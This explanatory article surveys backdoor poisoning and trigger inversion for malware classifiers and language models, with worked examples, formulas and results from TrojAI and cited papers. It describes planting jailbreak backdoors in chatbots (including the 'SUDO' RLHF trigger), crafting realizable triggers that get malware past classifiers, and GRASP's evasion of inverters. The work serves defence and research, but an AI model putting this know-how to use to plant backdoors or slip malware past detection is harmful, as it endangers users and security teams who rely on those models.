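# Recovering backdoor triggers from malware feature vectors and from open-ended text

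## Backdoors, triggers and trigger inversion

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model that changes the model's behaviour when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger is present, such as classifying a virus as harmless or answering a request for bomb-making instructions. On inputs without the trigger, a backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary accuracy tests don't expose the backdoor. In trigger inversion, someone who has the model, and usually a small set of clean inputs, but doesn't know the trigger searches for an input pattern that activates the hidden rule.

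How well trigger inversion works depends heavily on the model's input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. The report also describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are so many possible text inputs. Malware classifiers, which take a fixed list of numbers, are among the easier cases for trigger inversion, and chatbots are among the harder ones.

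### Poisoning a malware classifier

Many malware classifiers take as input a feature vector that a separate program computes from the file. A feature vector is a fixed-length list of numbers in which each position always has the same meaning, such as the file's size or its number of sections. EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs, uses 2,351 numbers per file. The classifier returns one of a few labels, here 0 for benign and 1 for malicious.

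Security companies get much of their training data from platforms where anyone can upload files, and pools of antivirus engines label those files. An attacker can therefore contribute files but cannot choose their labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor. The attacker sets a few features of harmless files to chosen values and uploads the files. The attack is called clean-label poisoning because the engines correctly label these files benign. A classifier trained on them learns to treat this combination of values as strong evidence that a file is harmless, so the attacker gives real malware the same values to have it classified as benign.

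In one experiment, the trigger covered 8 of the 2,351 features, and the poisoned files made up 1% of the 600,000 in the training set. The test used only malware that a clean version of the classifier had caught. With the trigger added, the poisoned classifier caught less than 3% of this malware on average, while its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%. The experiment let the attacker set any feature freely, but many combinations of feature values are not realizable, meaning that no one can build them into a real file that still works.

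### Poisoning a chatbot

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The Llama-2 models often used in this field have about 32,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the sequence so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The output therefore has no fixed length, and the target behaviour can be as loosely defined as compliance with a harmful request.

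Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor of that kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their fine-tuning data mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions that ended in a trigger and had harmful answers. The resulting model refuses harmful questions unless the trigger follows them. The attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The same held when they trained models from scratch with a cruder backdoor that produces gibberish. In that experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. Adding clean data is therefore a poor defence, so defenders have to rely more on methods that inspect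 the finished model.

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that poisoned comparisons can plant a backdoor. They called it a universal jailbreak backdoor because its trigger, "SUDO", works on any harmful request. Reward models also help people find triggers, because they give harmful answers low scores and a search can look for triggers that lower the score.

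### Inversion as an optimisation problem

Nearly all the methods fit one template. Over candidate triggers $t$, find the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} L\big(f(x \oplus t),\, y^*\big) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(t).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ is a set of clean inputs, and $x \oplus t$ is the input $x$ combined with the candidate trigger $t$. The loss $L$ is small when the output is close to the target behaviour $y^*$. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts against a candidate.

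For a list of numbers, "combined" usually means overwritten. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, give the formula that most inverters inherited from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for images. In slightly different letters it is

$$x \oplus t = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot v.$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 at each position that the trigger overwrites and a 0 elsewhere, $v$ holds the new values, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The trigger's size is the number of 1s in the mask. For text, combining the trigger with the input generally means adding tokens to the prompt. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams had to find the string that most lowered the average reward of the answers when appended to every question. High rewards meant safe answers, so the reward served as the loss. The rules required triggers to have 5 to 15 tokens,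 and this limit replaced the size penalty.

Trigger inversion penalises the size of the trigger because the problem otherwise has trivial solutions. For example, if all 2,351 features are overwritten with those of a text editor, any decent classifier, poisoned or not, will classify the result as benign.

The template has four parts, and a method can fail at any of them.

- The *candidate space* is the set of triggers under consideration: which features may change and to what values, or which tokens in what number. Outside information can shrink it. One source is sibling models, fine-tuned from the same base model, whose weights an investigator can compare directly.
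- The *score* is the quantity to minimise, loss and penalty together. A bad score defeats even a perfect search. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, poisoned a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, using the trigger "Tell me seriously." They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how far each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". Words like "Effective" came out on top, and "seriously" came 830th.
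- The *search procedure* settles which candidate to try next. It may try them all, swap one token at random, or follow the gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the loss fastest.
- The *acceptance test* is the rule for deciding whether the best candidate is good enough to count. Every model, clean ones included, has a best candidate. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, with detectors reacting to plain misclassification or to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a model that nobody has poisoned.

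### Detection, a working trigger, the planted trigger

Success at inversion can mean three things. The least demanding is detection, which means correctly deciding that a model has a backdoor. More demanding is finding a working trigger, meaning any pattern that produces the target behaviour. The most demanding is recovering the planted trigger, the exact pattern the attacker used during poisoning. A method can achieve one of these without achieving all three, as a small example can show.

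Suppose a classifier reads four yes-or-no features of a file: whether its code is packed to hide it (P), whether it adds itself to the startup programs (S), whether it carries a debug record (R), and whether it has an empty extra section (E). A file is malware exactly when P or S is 1, and a clean classifier has learned that rule. An attacker then poisons the training data with harmless files in which R = 1 and E = 1, making that pair the planted trigger. Because training can produce any rule that fits the data, the poisoned classifier may learn a simpler one: if E = 1, answer "benign"; otherwise apply the P-or-S rule.

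Each feature can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which makes 81 candidates, few enough to try them all. The table shows scores for some of them on the six possible malware files that have E = 0. The loss is the share of files that the classifier still labels malicious, and each overwritten feature adds a penalty of 0.1.

| Features overwritten | Malware passed by backdoored model | Score | Malware passed by clean model | Score |
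|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 0 of 6 | 1.10 | 0 of 6 | 1.10 |
| E = 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.10 | 0 of 6 | 1.10 |
| R = 1, E = 1 (planted) | 6 of 6 | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 1.20 |
| P = 0 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| P = 0, S = 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.20 | 6 of 6 | 0.20 |

The best candidate for the backdoored model is E = 1, which works on every file but isn't the planted trigger. The search was already exhaustive, so a better one would not help. A different score would not help either, because R has no effect on the model's output, and so no one could learn from the model that R was part of the attacker's pattern.

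In the last row, setting P and S to 0 gets every file past both models because the file is no longer malware. On the backdoored model, this change ties with the planted trigger. An investigator can rule it out by excluding changes that would disable the malware from the candidate space, or by having the acceptance test require a score below the 0.20 that a clean model also reaches.

A backdoor can also be detected without knowing its trigger. Of the 16 possible inputs, the clean model labels 12 as malicious and the backdoored model labels 6. This difference shows that something is wrong with the second model, but a model whose trigger was R instead of E would also label 6 as malicious, so the total does not identify the trigger.

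Trigger inversion can recover text that is related to the trigger but does not activate the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe PICCOLO, an inverter for text classifiers that produces a list of likely trigger words, which may not set off the backdoor even in combination. It flags a model that is unusually sensitive to the presence of any word on the list. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Out of 512 texts generated by the suspect model, the method ranked second an ordinary question about the fourth book, which is on the right subject but does not activate the backdoor.

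Strings other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. In the contest that Rando and colleagues ran, one team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made one model's answers more harmful than the planted trigger did. The range of strings that work seems to vary by model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) sampled fragments of a five-token trigger. Single tokens activated the backdoor about half the time in one small model, while another family of models responded much less to fragments. When Souly and colleagues tested their chatbot with strings that merely resembled the trigger, it mostly kept refusing.

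The kind of success that matters depends on what the investigator wants to do next. Detection is enough for someone deciding whether to download a model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for this reason that a scanner need not recover the exact trigger. *CSO-LLM* is aimed at more ambitious uses, such as catching attackers as they use the backdoor and cleaning the training data, which require the planted trigger or something close to it. A filter that looks for the contest team's string would not catch an attacker who types the original. Li and colleagues also complain that none of the earlier text inverters they reviewed had been shown to recover the true trigger.

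### What the usual measures count

The attack success rate of a trigger is the share of inputs carrying it that produce the target behaviour. In the toy example, it is 100% for E = 1 and 33% for P = 0. For a classifier, calculating the rate only requires counting these inputs. For a chatbot, a person or program must also judge whether each answer complies, and Souly and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o. The rate measures how well a trigger works, but not whether it is the planted one.

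ROC-AUC is used to evaluate detectors, which give each model a suspicion score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean models score 0.6 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC as its main measure after finding that its earlier one, cross-entropy, penalized detectors that ranked models well but whose confidence was poorly calibrated.

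ROC-AUC measures how well a method detects backdoored models, not whether it recovers their triggers. In TrojAI's first malware round, a detector that computed simple statistics of each model's weights reached 0.99 without proposing a trigger. Reese and colleagues' table of results for the inversion methods also gives ROC-AUC and cross-entropy for each round. An inverter that scores an ROC-AUC of 0.92 in that table may have recovered most of the planted triggers or hardly any.

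## How a malware feature vector limits the possible triggers

The four-feature classifier above had 81 candidate triggers, and an investigator could list them all before looking at the model. Real malware classifiers have from 135 features to more than a million, but the investigator still knows in advance how many positions the input has, what each position means, what values it can take, and which few labels the model can return. The target label in the attack of Severi and colleagues is always "benign", so one search is enough, whereas a model with many labels might need one search per label.

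*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli et al., 2023) lists further properties of tabular data. Each feature has its own distribution, so a value that is ordinary in one position can be absurd in another. Some positions exclude each other because together they encode a single choice from a list. The order of the positions has no meaning. A trigger that uses the timestamp uses the same position in every file, so there is no need to look for it elsewhere.

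### Three feature sets

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) computes the 2,351 numbers from eight groups of properties of a Windows program, without running it. Some positions hold a single fact, such as the file's size, the timestamp in its header or the number of web addresses in its text. Another 512 positions form two histograms of the file's bytes. Each histogram sums to 1, so raising one position always lowers others.

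Lists of names need different treatment, because a program can import any number of functions from Windows libraries. Anderson and Roth use a hash function, which turns any text into a number, to assign each name to one of a fixed set of bins, so the vector is the same length for every file. The bins for imported functions, exported functions and file sections take up 1,558 of the 2,351 positions. Many names share each bin, and it is very hard to work backwards from a desired bin value to names that would produce it. EMBER remains a common benchmark. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on a later release with revised features.

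Mimicus is a software library that turns a PDF into 135 numbers, including its page count and number of JavaScript objects. Severi et al. and the TrojAI programme both used it on Contagio, a collection of harmless and malicious PDFs.

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, collected strings from each Android app's code and from its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it wants. Each distinct string has its own position in the feature vector, which holds 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. For example, an app that asks to send text messages has a 1 at SEND_SMS. Arp and colleagues counted roughly 545,000 features in about 129,000 apps, while Reese and colleagues give 525,000 for the same dataset.

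The length of a Drebin vector depends on which apps are in the training set. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) got 389,957 features from an approximate reconstruction of the original dataset, and between 1.2 and 1.5 million from apps dated 2017 to 2019. About nine in ten were component names and network addresses, which developers can choose freely. Most features were redundant or useless, and a subset about a thousand times smaller performed about as well as the full set.

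The redundancy among Drebin's features makes it usable for neural networks. TrojAI's evaluators trained a simple network on a reduced set of features and reached 99% accuracy. Trigger inversion only has to search this reduced set, because a feature the model never receives can't be part of a trigger.

### Choosing features and values with SHAP

An attacker who can change only a few features has to decide which ones to change and what to set them to. Severi and colleagues make both choices with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one file among the file's features. A feature with a positive SHAP value pushed the output towards "malware", and one with a negative value pushed it towards "benign". The attacker doesn't need the victim's model, because backdoors designed with SHAP values from a stand-in model with the same feature set also worked.

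One rule selects the features. In its simplest form, it adds up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all files and takes the features with the largest totals. A separate rule then selects a value for each feature, always from among the values that occur in harmless training files. The attacker can take the rarest value, so that few clean files compete with the poisoned ones. Or the attacker can take the value $v$ that minimises

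$$\frac{1}{c_v} + \sum_{x_v \in X} |S_{x_v}|,$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times the value occurs in the data $X$, and the sum runs over the SHAP values $S_{x_v}$ attached to it. The first term favours common values, which attract less attention. The second favours values that don't push the model strongly either way, so that the poisoned files have little existing evidence to overcome.

The attacker then plants the trigger by clean-label poisoning. When each feature was chosen separately, the combination no longer matched any clean file in the dataset after three or four features, which makes the poisoned files stand out. Severi and colleagues therefore also tried a greedy method, which picks the feature most strongly associated with "benign" and gives it a common value that is also associated with "benign". It then discards every file without that value and repeats the procedure on the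 remaining files until the trigger is large enough. On Windows files, triggers of up to 32 features built this way still matched hundreds or thousands of real files. Such a trigger also makes an investigator's work harder, because it consists of values that a clean model already associates with harmless software.

The table shows how much triggered malware the poisoned classifiers still caught, averaged over five runs. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The attacker could set any EMBER feature. The decision tree results used separate selection with the formula above, and the neural network results used the greedy method.

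| Classifier | Features in trigger | 3,000 poisoned files (0.5%) | 6,000 (1%) | 12,000 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 4 | 55.9% | 40.3% | 20.1% |
| Decision trees | 8 | 10.1% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| Decision trees | 16 | 1.0% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Neural network | 16 | 11.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Neural network | 32 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Neural network | 128 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With decision trees, the attack improved with more features and with more poisoned files. With the neural network, the number of features mattered much more than the number of poisoned files, which hardly mattered in this range. When Severi and colleagues used separate selection on the network instead, extra poison even seemed to weaken the attack. With 16 features, the share of malware caught rose from 21% at 3,000 poisoned files to 54% at 12,000. The network needed fairly large triggers, which is inconvenient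 for trigger inversion because the usual score penalises them.

Some backdoors in tabular data are smaller. Pleiter and colleagues often got an attack success rate near 100% by changing a single feature in tables about forests, particle physics, loans and astronomy. Their attacker could usually change the labels of the poisoned records, which the malware attacker cannot do. But when they left the labels correct, the success rate still exceeded 90% in most experiments.

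### Triggers that fit into a working file

The results in the table are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value that occurs in harmless files, even if the resulting trigger is not realizable. To test the attack with only realizable triggers, Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that tries to give any Windows program a chosen set of feature values.

They first gave up on all the hashed features, for the reason given above, which left 35 features that they could edit directly. Some of these depend on each other. Adding a writable section to a file, for example, raises the number of writable sections and also the total number of sections, so a trigger that sets both numbers may contradict itself. After removing features that more than one other feature affects, they had 17:

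- seven version numbers, such as those of the linker and the operating system;
- four counts of particular kinds of section, such as writable or empty ones;
- four counts of strings, namely file paths, registry keys, web addresses and the "MZ" marker of Windows programs;
- the file's size and its timestamp.

One trigger for the decision trees required 279 web addresses, 41 writable sections, a size of 1,202,385 bytes and an operating system version of 38,078. Windows has never had a version with that number, but version numbers are easy to edit.

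The restriction made the attack much less effective. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the decision trees caught 56% of triggered malware when the attacker selected features separately with the formula above and 83% when the attacker used the greedy method, compared with almost none when the attacker could freely choose 16 features. The neural network caught 41% when the trigger used rare values and 85% when it came from the greedy method. Severi and colleagues describe the attack as only slightly less effective under this restriction, which seems generous given these numbers. They also report that poisoning 2% instead of 1% made up for the restriction when attacking the decision trees. Even at 1%, getting 44% of triggered malware past a security product would be useful to an attacker.

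Whether a trigger is realizable also depends on the file. A tool can add bytes to a program fairly safely, but it can't shrink one to a chosen size. Severi and colleagues tried to apply their triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated system that watches what a program does. The trigger for the decision trees failed to fit 25 of the harmless programs, nearly always because the file was already too big. The other 75 still came out as benign, so they would have kept the label that the attack relies on. Of the 100 malicious programs, 47 could be given the trigger and still behaved maliciously. The sandbox had recognised 93 of the 100 as malicious before the change, so the trigger accounts for most of the loss. An attacker can tolerate this loss because the attack needs only a small share of the available harmless files, and the attacker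 can write new malware to fit the trigger.

For PDFs, the Mimicus tool listed 35 of the 135 features as modifiable, and bugs in the tool reduced this to 30. Severi and colleagues read the features back from each altered PDF, because changing one feature can alter others, such as those that depend on size. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned, the classifier caught only 21% of the malware that carried a 30-feature trigger.

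For Android apps, the researchers allowed changes to only two of Drebin's eight groups of features, the hardware components and the permissions that an app requests. An attacker can add either by editing one line of the manifest. They did not allow removals, because an app that loses a permission may stop working. Because there were so many features, they used a simple statistical model to select 991 before computing SHAP values. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the classifier detected 43% of malware carrying a 30-feature trigger.

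TrojAI's evaluators adapted this method for the programme's malware rounds, as Reese and colleagues describe. For the PDF round, they trained small neural networks with two to seven layers. To make a trigger, they ranked the features by SHAP on a clean model, took the top features (between 3 and 30 of them), and set these either all to their most common values or all to their rarest. They put the trigger into harmless samples without changing the labels, and used Mimicus to discard every altered vector that no valid PDF could have. For the Android round, they confined the triggers to hardware components and permissions, as Severi and colleagues had.

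Two other kinds of round used inputs with fewer fixed meanings. In the rounds on network traffic, the models read the first 784 bytes of a session as a small image. The evaluators placed triggers only in the payload, the part of a packet that carries its content, so that the packet headers stayed valid. In a round on packers, which are tools that compress or disguise programs, the models read the raw bytes of Windows files, so investigators had no short list of meaningful features to start from. The trigger was an arbitrary sequence of bytes in a new section of the file.

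### Counting the candidates

Realizability limits which features the attacker can use in a trigger, so the investigator has fewer possible triggers to search. Suppose the investigator already knows what value each feature would take if it belonged to the trigger, and only needs to find the mask, which specifies the features that do belong. With $n$ features, there are $2^n$ possible masks, including the one that changes nothing. The table assumes, for illustration, that a computer can test 100 masks per second.

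| Features that the trigger may use | Number of masks | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 17 editable EMBER features | $2^{17}$ = 131,072 | 22 minutes |
| 30 editable PDF features | $2^{30}$ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4 months |
| All 135 PDF features | $2^{135}$ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁴⁰ | 10³¹ years |

A computer a billion times faster would still take 10²² years for the last row. Even the smallest of the three feature sets therefore has far too many candidate triggers to enumerate if every feature can change, although the set of candidates is finite and precisely defined.

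The number of possible triggers also depends on the values each feature can take. If each of the 17 EMBER features could be left unchanged or set to either its most common or its rarest value, there would be $3^{17}$, or about 129 million, candidates, and testing them would take 15 days. With ten possible values per feature, there would be $11^{17}$, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, candidates, and testing them would take 160 million years. A feature such as a timestamp can take many more than ten values. The Android triggers avoid this problem because an attacker who can only add entries can only set features to 1, so the mask describes the whole trigger.

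A limit on the trigger's size helps more. There are only 400,995 ways to choose 3 of the 135 PDF features, and testing them all at the same speed would take a little over an hour. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 30. TrojAI's PDF triggers ranged from 3 to 30 features, so an investigator who knew the right values could have found the smallest triggers by brute force, but not the largest.

Knowing how the attacker chose the trigger narrows the search most. The evaluators used 28 possible sizes for those PDF triggers and two ways of setting the values, and SHAP determined the rest. An investigator with the same ranking of features would have only 56 candidates to test. However, the ranking would vary with the clean model used to produce it, and a real attacker wouldn't publish the method.

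Narrowing the search space risks excluding the actual trigger. The 17 EMBER features are those that one research team could control with relative ease, and Severi and colleagues expect better tools to extend the list. Limiting feature values to those in clean data carries a similar risk. Pleiter and colleagues tested triggers that set a feature to its maximum plus 10% of its range, which a search within the observed range would miss.

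The biggest assumption behind all these counts is that the trigger overwrites features with fixed values. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, built one for general tabular data that doesn't. Their attacker adds the same list of numbers $\delta$ to every record and then clips each feature to its normal range:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x + \delta).$$

If $\delta$ adds 5 to a feature that runs from 0 to 100, a value of 20 becomes 25 and a value of 60 becomes 65. Both values stay within bounds, but the triggered records needn't share any particular value. A search over masks and fixed values could try all its candidates without testing this trigger. To include it, the investigator would also have to search over changes to the features.

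## Recovering a trigger from a feature vector

When there are too many candidates to test them all, an investigator can start from an arbitrary one and follow the model's gradient until the score stops falling. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into what became the standard inversion method for image classifiers. Attempts to apply it to malware have worked poorly so far, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the search itself.

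### Neural Cleanse, one label at a time

The method compares distances. Suppose a clean model recognises traffic signs. To make it read every sign as a stop sign, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. If an attacker has planted a trigger for "stop sign", changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough. In symbols,

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall \to i}.$$

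Here $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ is the smallest change that sends inputs of every kind to label $i$, $t$ is the attacker's target label, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the planted trigger. The left-hand inequality is true by definition, as long as the trigger works on every input. The right-hand inequality is an assumption that the attacker kept the trigger small and that no other label is nearly as easy to reach.

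For each label, the investigator minimises the loss plus $\lambda|m|$ over masks $m$ and values $v$, where $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's entries. As before, each input $x$ becomes $(1-m)\odot x + m \odot v$. An attacker's mask usually contains only 0s and 1s, but the search also allows values in between so that it can follow a gradient. If a pixel is 30% overwritten, for example, the gradient shows whether 31% would be better. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern kept shrinking while still sending more than 99% of the images to the chosen label.

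This produces one pattern per label, and the investigator then checks whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues calculate an anomaly index for each pattern by taking the distance of its size from the median size and dividing it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. A label counts as infected if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

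Suppose a model has ten labels and the patterns have sizes 12, 55, 60, 62, 66, 70, 72, 75, 80 and 88. The median size is 68 and the median distance from it is 7.5. The smallest pattern has an index of 56 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 5.0, so its label counts as infected. The next smallest has an index of only 1.2.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The method also flagged some uninfected labels in the backdoored models. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, for example, it found the infected label but also flagged 23 uninfected ones. Checking that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, but a malware classifier has only two labels and would take much less time.

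Even on images, the recovered patterns differed from the planted ones. Four of the models had a white square in a corner as their trigger, and for these the search found a pattern in the correct corner that was slightly or much smaller. For a face recogniser with 65 labels, the recovered mask summed to 171, compared with 576 for the planted square. In the other two models, whose triggers the attackers had designed to excite particular neurons, the recovered pattern appeared in a different part of the image and was less than a fifth of the planted size. All six recovered patterns still fooled the models more than 97.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn the exact shape of its trigger, and that the search's penalty on size removes every pixel that isn't needed to fool the network.

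### From pixels to Boolean features and counts

Boolean features make the search simpler, because the mask alone describes a trigger that only adds entries to an Android app. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, adapted Neural Cleanse in this way after consulting Wang's team. Their combination rule is

$$x \oplus t = (1-m)\odot x + m,$$

and they round each entry of the mask to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5. The rounding matters, because no app can be 40% in possession of a permission. A mask with 0.4 in fifty places might fool the network and then vanish completely when someone rounds it, so the success rate only means something if the investigator measures it afterwards.

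A small example shows how the gradient and the penalty work against each other. Suppose that, for any piece of malware, a backdoored network computes the score

$$z = 4 - 2a - 5e - 0.1n$$

and gives the file a probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of being malicious. Here $a$ is 1 if the file has an icon, $e$ is 1 if it has an empty extra section, and $n$ is its number of web addresses. The 4 comes from the features that make the file malware, which the search may not touch. Harmless files more often have icons and web addresses, so a clean network would also have learned those two terms. The term $-5e$ is the backdoor.

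Take a file with no icon, no extra section and five web addresses. Its score is 3.5, so $P$ is 0.97. The investigator wants to know which of three changes belong to the trigger: adding an icon, adding the section, or raising the number of addresses to 20. Fully overwriting these features would lower the score by 2, 5 and 1.5 respectively. With the loss $\log(1+e^z)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the gradient for each mask entry is

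$$1 - P \times (\text{how far a full overwrite lowers } z).$$

A negative gradient means the entry should grow. The three gradients start at −0.94, −3.85 and −0.46, so all three entries grow at first. The table shows the search, in which each step subtracts 0.2 times the gradient and no entry may go below 0.

| Step | Icon | Extra section | Web addresses | Probability of "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
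| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.21 |

After the first step, the network's output already leans towards "benign", so any further change gains less. The gain for the icon is now 0.30 × 2, or about 0.6, which is less than the penalty of 1. The gain for the web addresses is also below the penalty, so both entries shrink back to 0. Only the extra section still gains more than the penalty. Rounding the final mask leaves that one feature, and with it the network classifies the file as benign ($P = 0.18$).

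The example fixed the number of web addresses at 20. If the search can also choose this number, it can return a false trigger. With 50 addresses, any malware without the icon or the section scores −1, and the network classifies it as benign. This trigger changes one feature, just as the real one does, but it would work equally well on the clean network. The penalty doesn't prevent this because $|m|$ measures how many features change, not how far they move. An investigator therefore needs a sensible upper limit for each count or a second penalty on distance.

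A file's size can run into millions of bytes, while its number of writable sections is rarely large, so an investigator has to rescale the features before one step length can suit both. The investigator also has to round the resulting counts to whole numbers. The search has to start with the mask partly switched on, because a value has no influence on the input, and therefore no gradient, while its mask entry is 0.

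Some triggers don't set fixed values. For Windows programs, Yang and colleagues built triggers that replace a feature's value $x_i$ with $1 - x_i$, so that 0.2 becomes 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. A search for fixed values doesn't suit these triggers, just as it doesn't suit those in *CatBack*. An investigator who thinks of this possibility can easily adapt the search by replacing $v$ with $1-x$ and searching over the mask alone. The triggers were not always small. Across ten malware families, they used between 3 and 381 of the 2,381 features. For the family with 381, the researchers reduced the number to 69 by raising their penalty on size, but an attacker needs to shrink a trigger only as far as stealth requires.

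### Searching tree ensembles without gradients

Many malware classifiers, including the one that Severi and colleagues attacked most successfully, are ensembles of decision trees. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. If the threshold for web addresses is 50, going from 50 to 51 may change the classifier's output, but going from 20 to 30 won't. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so Neural Cleanse can't use it to search for a trigger.

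An investigator can still change a feature, run the ensemble and see how far its score moves. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that some inverters for neural networks already work this way, querying the model without looking inside it. The thresholds even help, because they divide each feature's range into a few intervals within which the output can't change. If the trees compare the number of web addresses only with 10, 50 and 200, trying 5, 30, 100 and 300 covers every possibility.

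The simplest search of this kind is greedy. The investigator tests every single change, keeps the best, then tests every second change on top of it, and so on. With the 17 editable EMBER features and ten values for each, finding a trigger of eight features takes 1,080 tests, or about 11 seconds at the 100 tests per second assumed earlier. But a greedy search works only if each correct feature improves the result by itself. If the ensemble responds only when three features are right together, the first two rounds can't identify any of them, and the search keeps unrelated changes instead.

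Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the ensemble, invert the network to get a candidate trigger, and test that candidate on the ensemble. But the network will only copy the backdoor if some of its training inputs trigger it, and the investigator doesn't know which inputs do. These are all ordinary techniques for models without gradients, but published tests of them on backdoored malware ensembles are hard to find, so it is unclear how well they would work.

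Even a neural network may not provide useful gradients, though. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a refinement that an attacker can add to an existing backdoor. Its inventors noticed that a backdoored model's output tends to change slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, which gives a gradient search a broad target. GRASP alters the model so that its output changes faster there, which lets the backdoor evade gradient-based inverters.

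### TrojAI's malware rounds

The largest body of results on backdoored malware classifiers comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019 and ran in rounds. In each round, evaluators, including the US standards institute NIST, trained clean and backdoored models. They released some of these with the answers and kept the others on a closed server. Competing teams submitted programs that had to return the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor, but the teams didn't have to submit a trigger.

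The table gives the ROC-AUC in three malware rounds for teams from ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, and SRI International, a research institute in California. ICSI's detector used only weight statistics. The final report lists the SRI figures among its results for trigger inversion.

| Round | What the classifiers read | ICSI, weights only | SRI, listed under inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
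| PDF files, 2022 | 135 features | 0.99 | not listed |
| Android apps, 2023 | a reduced set of Drebin features | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, 2024 | 784 raw bytes | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The SRI figures measure detection, and the report gives little reason to think that they came from recovering triggers. Its section on SRI's methods describes one inverter for image classifiers and another for models that combine images with text, along with several ways of detecting backdoors in text and game-playing models. It describes no inverter for malware and gives no example of a recovered malware trigger. The table of inversion results also includes SRI's scores for game-playing agents, although Reese and colleagues write that the method they describe for those agents does no explicit trigger inversion. A score's inclusion in that table is therefore weak evidence that a trigger was recovered.

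ICSI's program never proposed a trigger, but it did as well as SRI's on Android apps and marginally better on network traffic. If SRI did search for triggers in these rounds, the search doesn't seem to have helped much.

The report's chapter on weight analysis gives SRI's results for the PDF round. A classifier trained on each model's raw weights scored 0.80, while one trained on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, computed on triggered inputs, scored 0.91. Triggered inputs evidently contain useful information even when the model outputs only a verdict.

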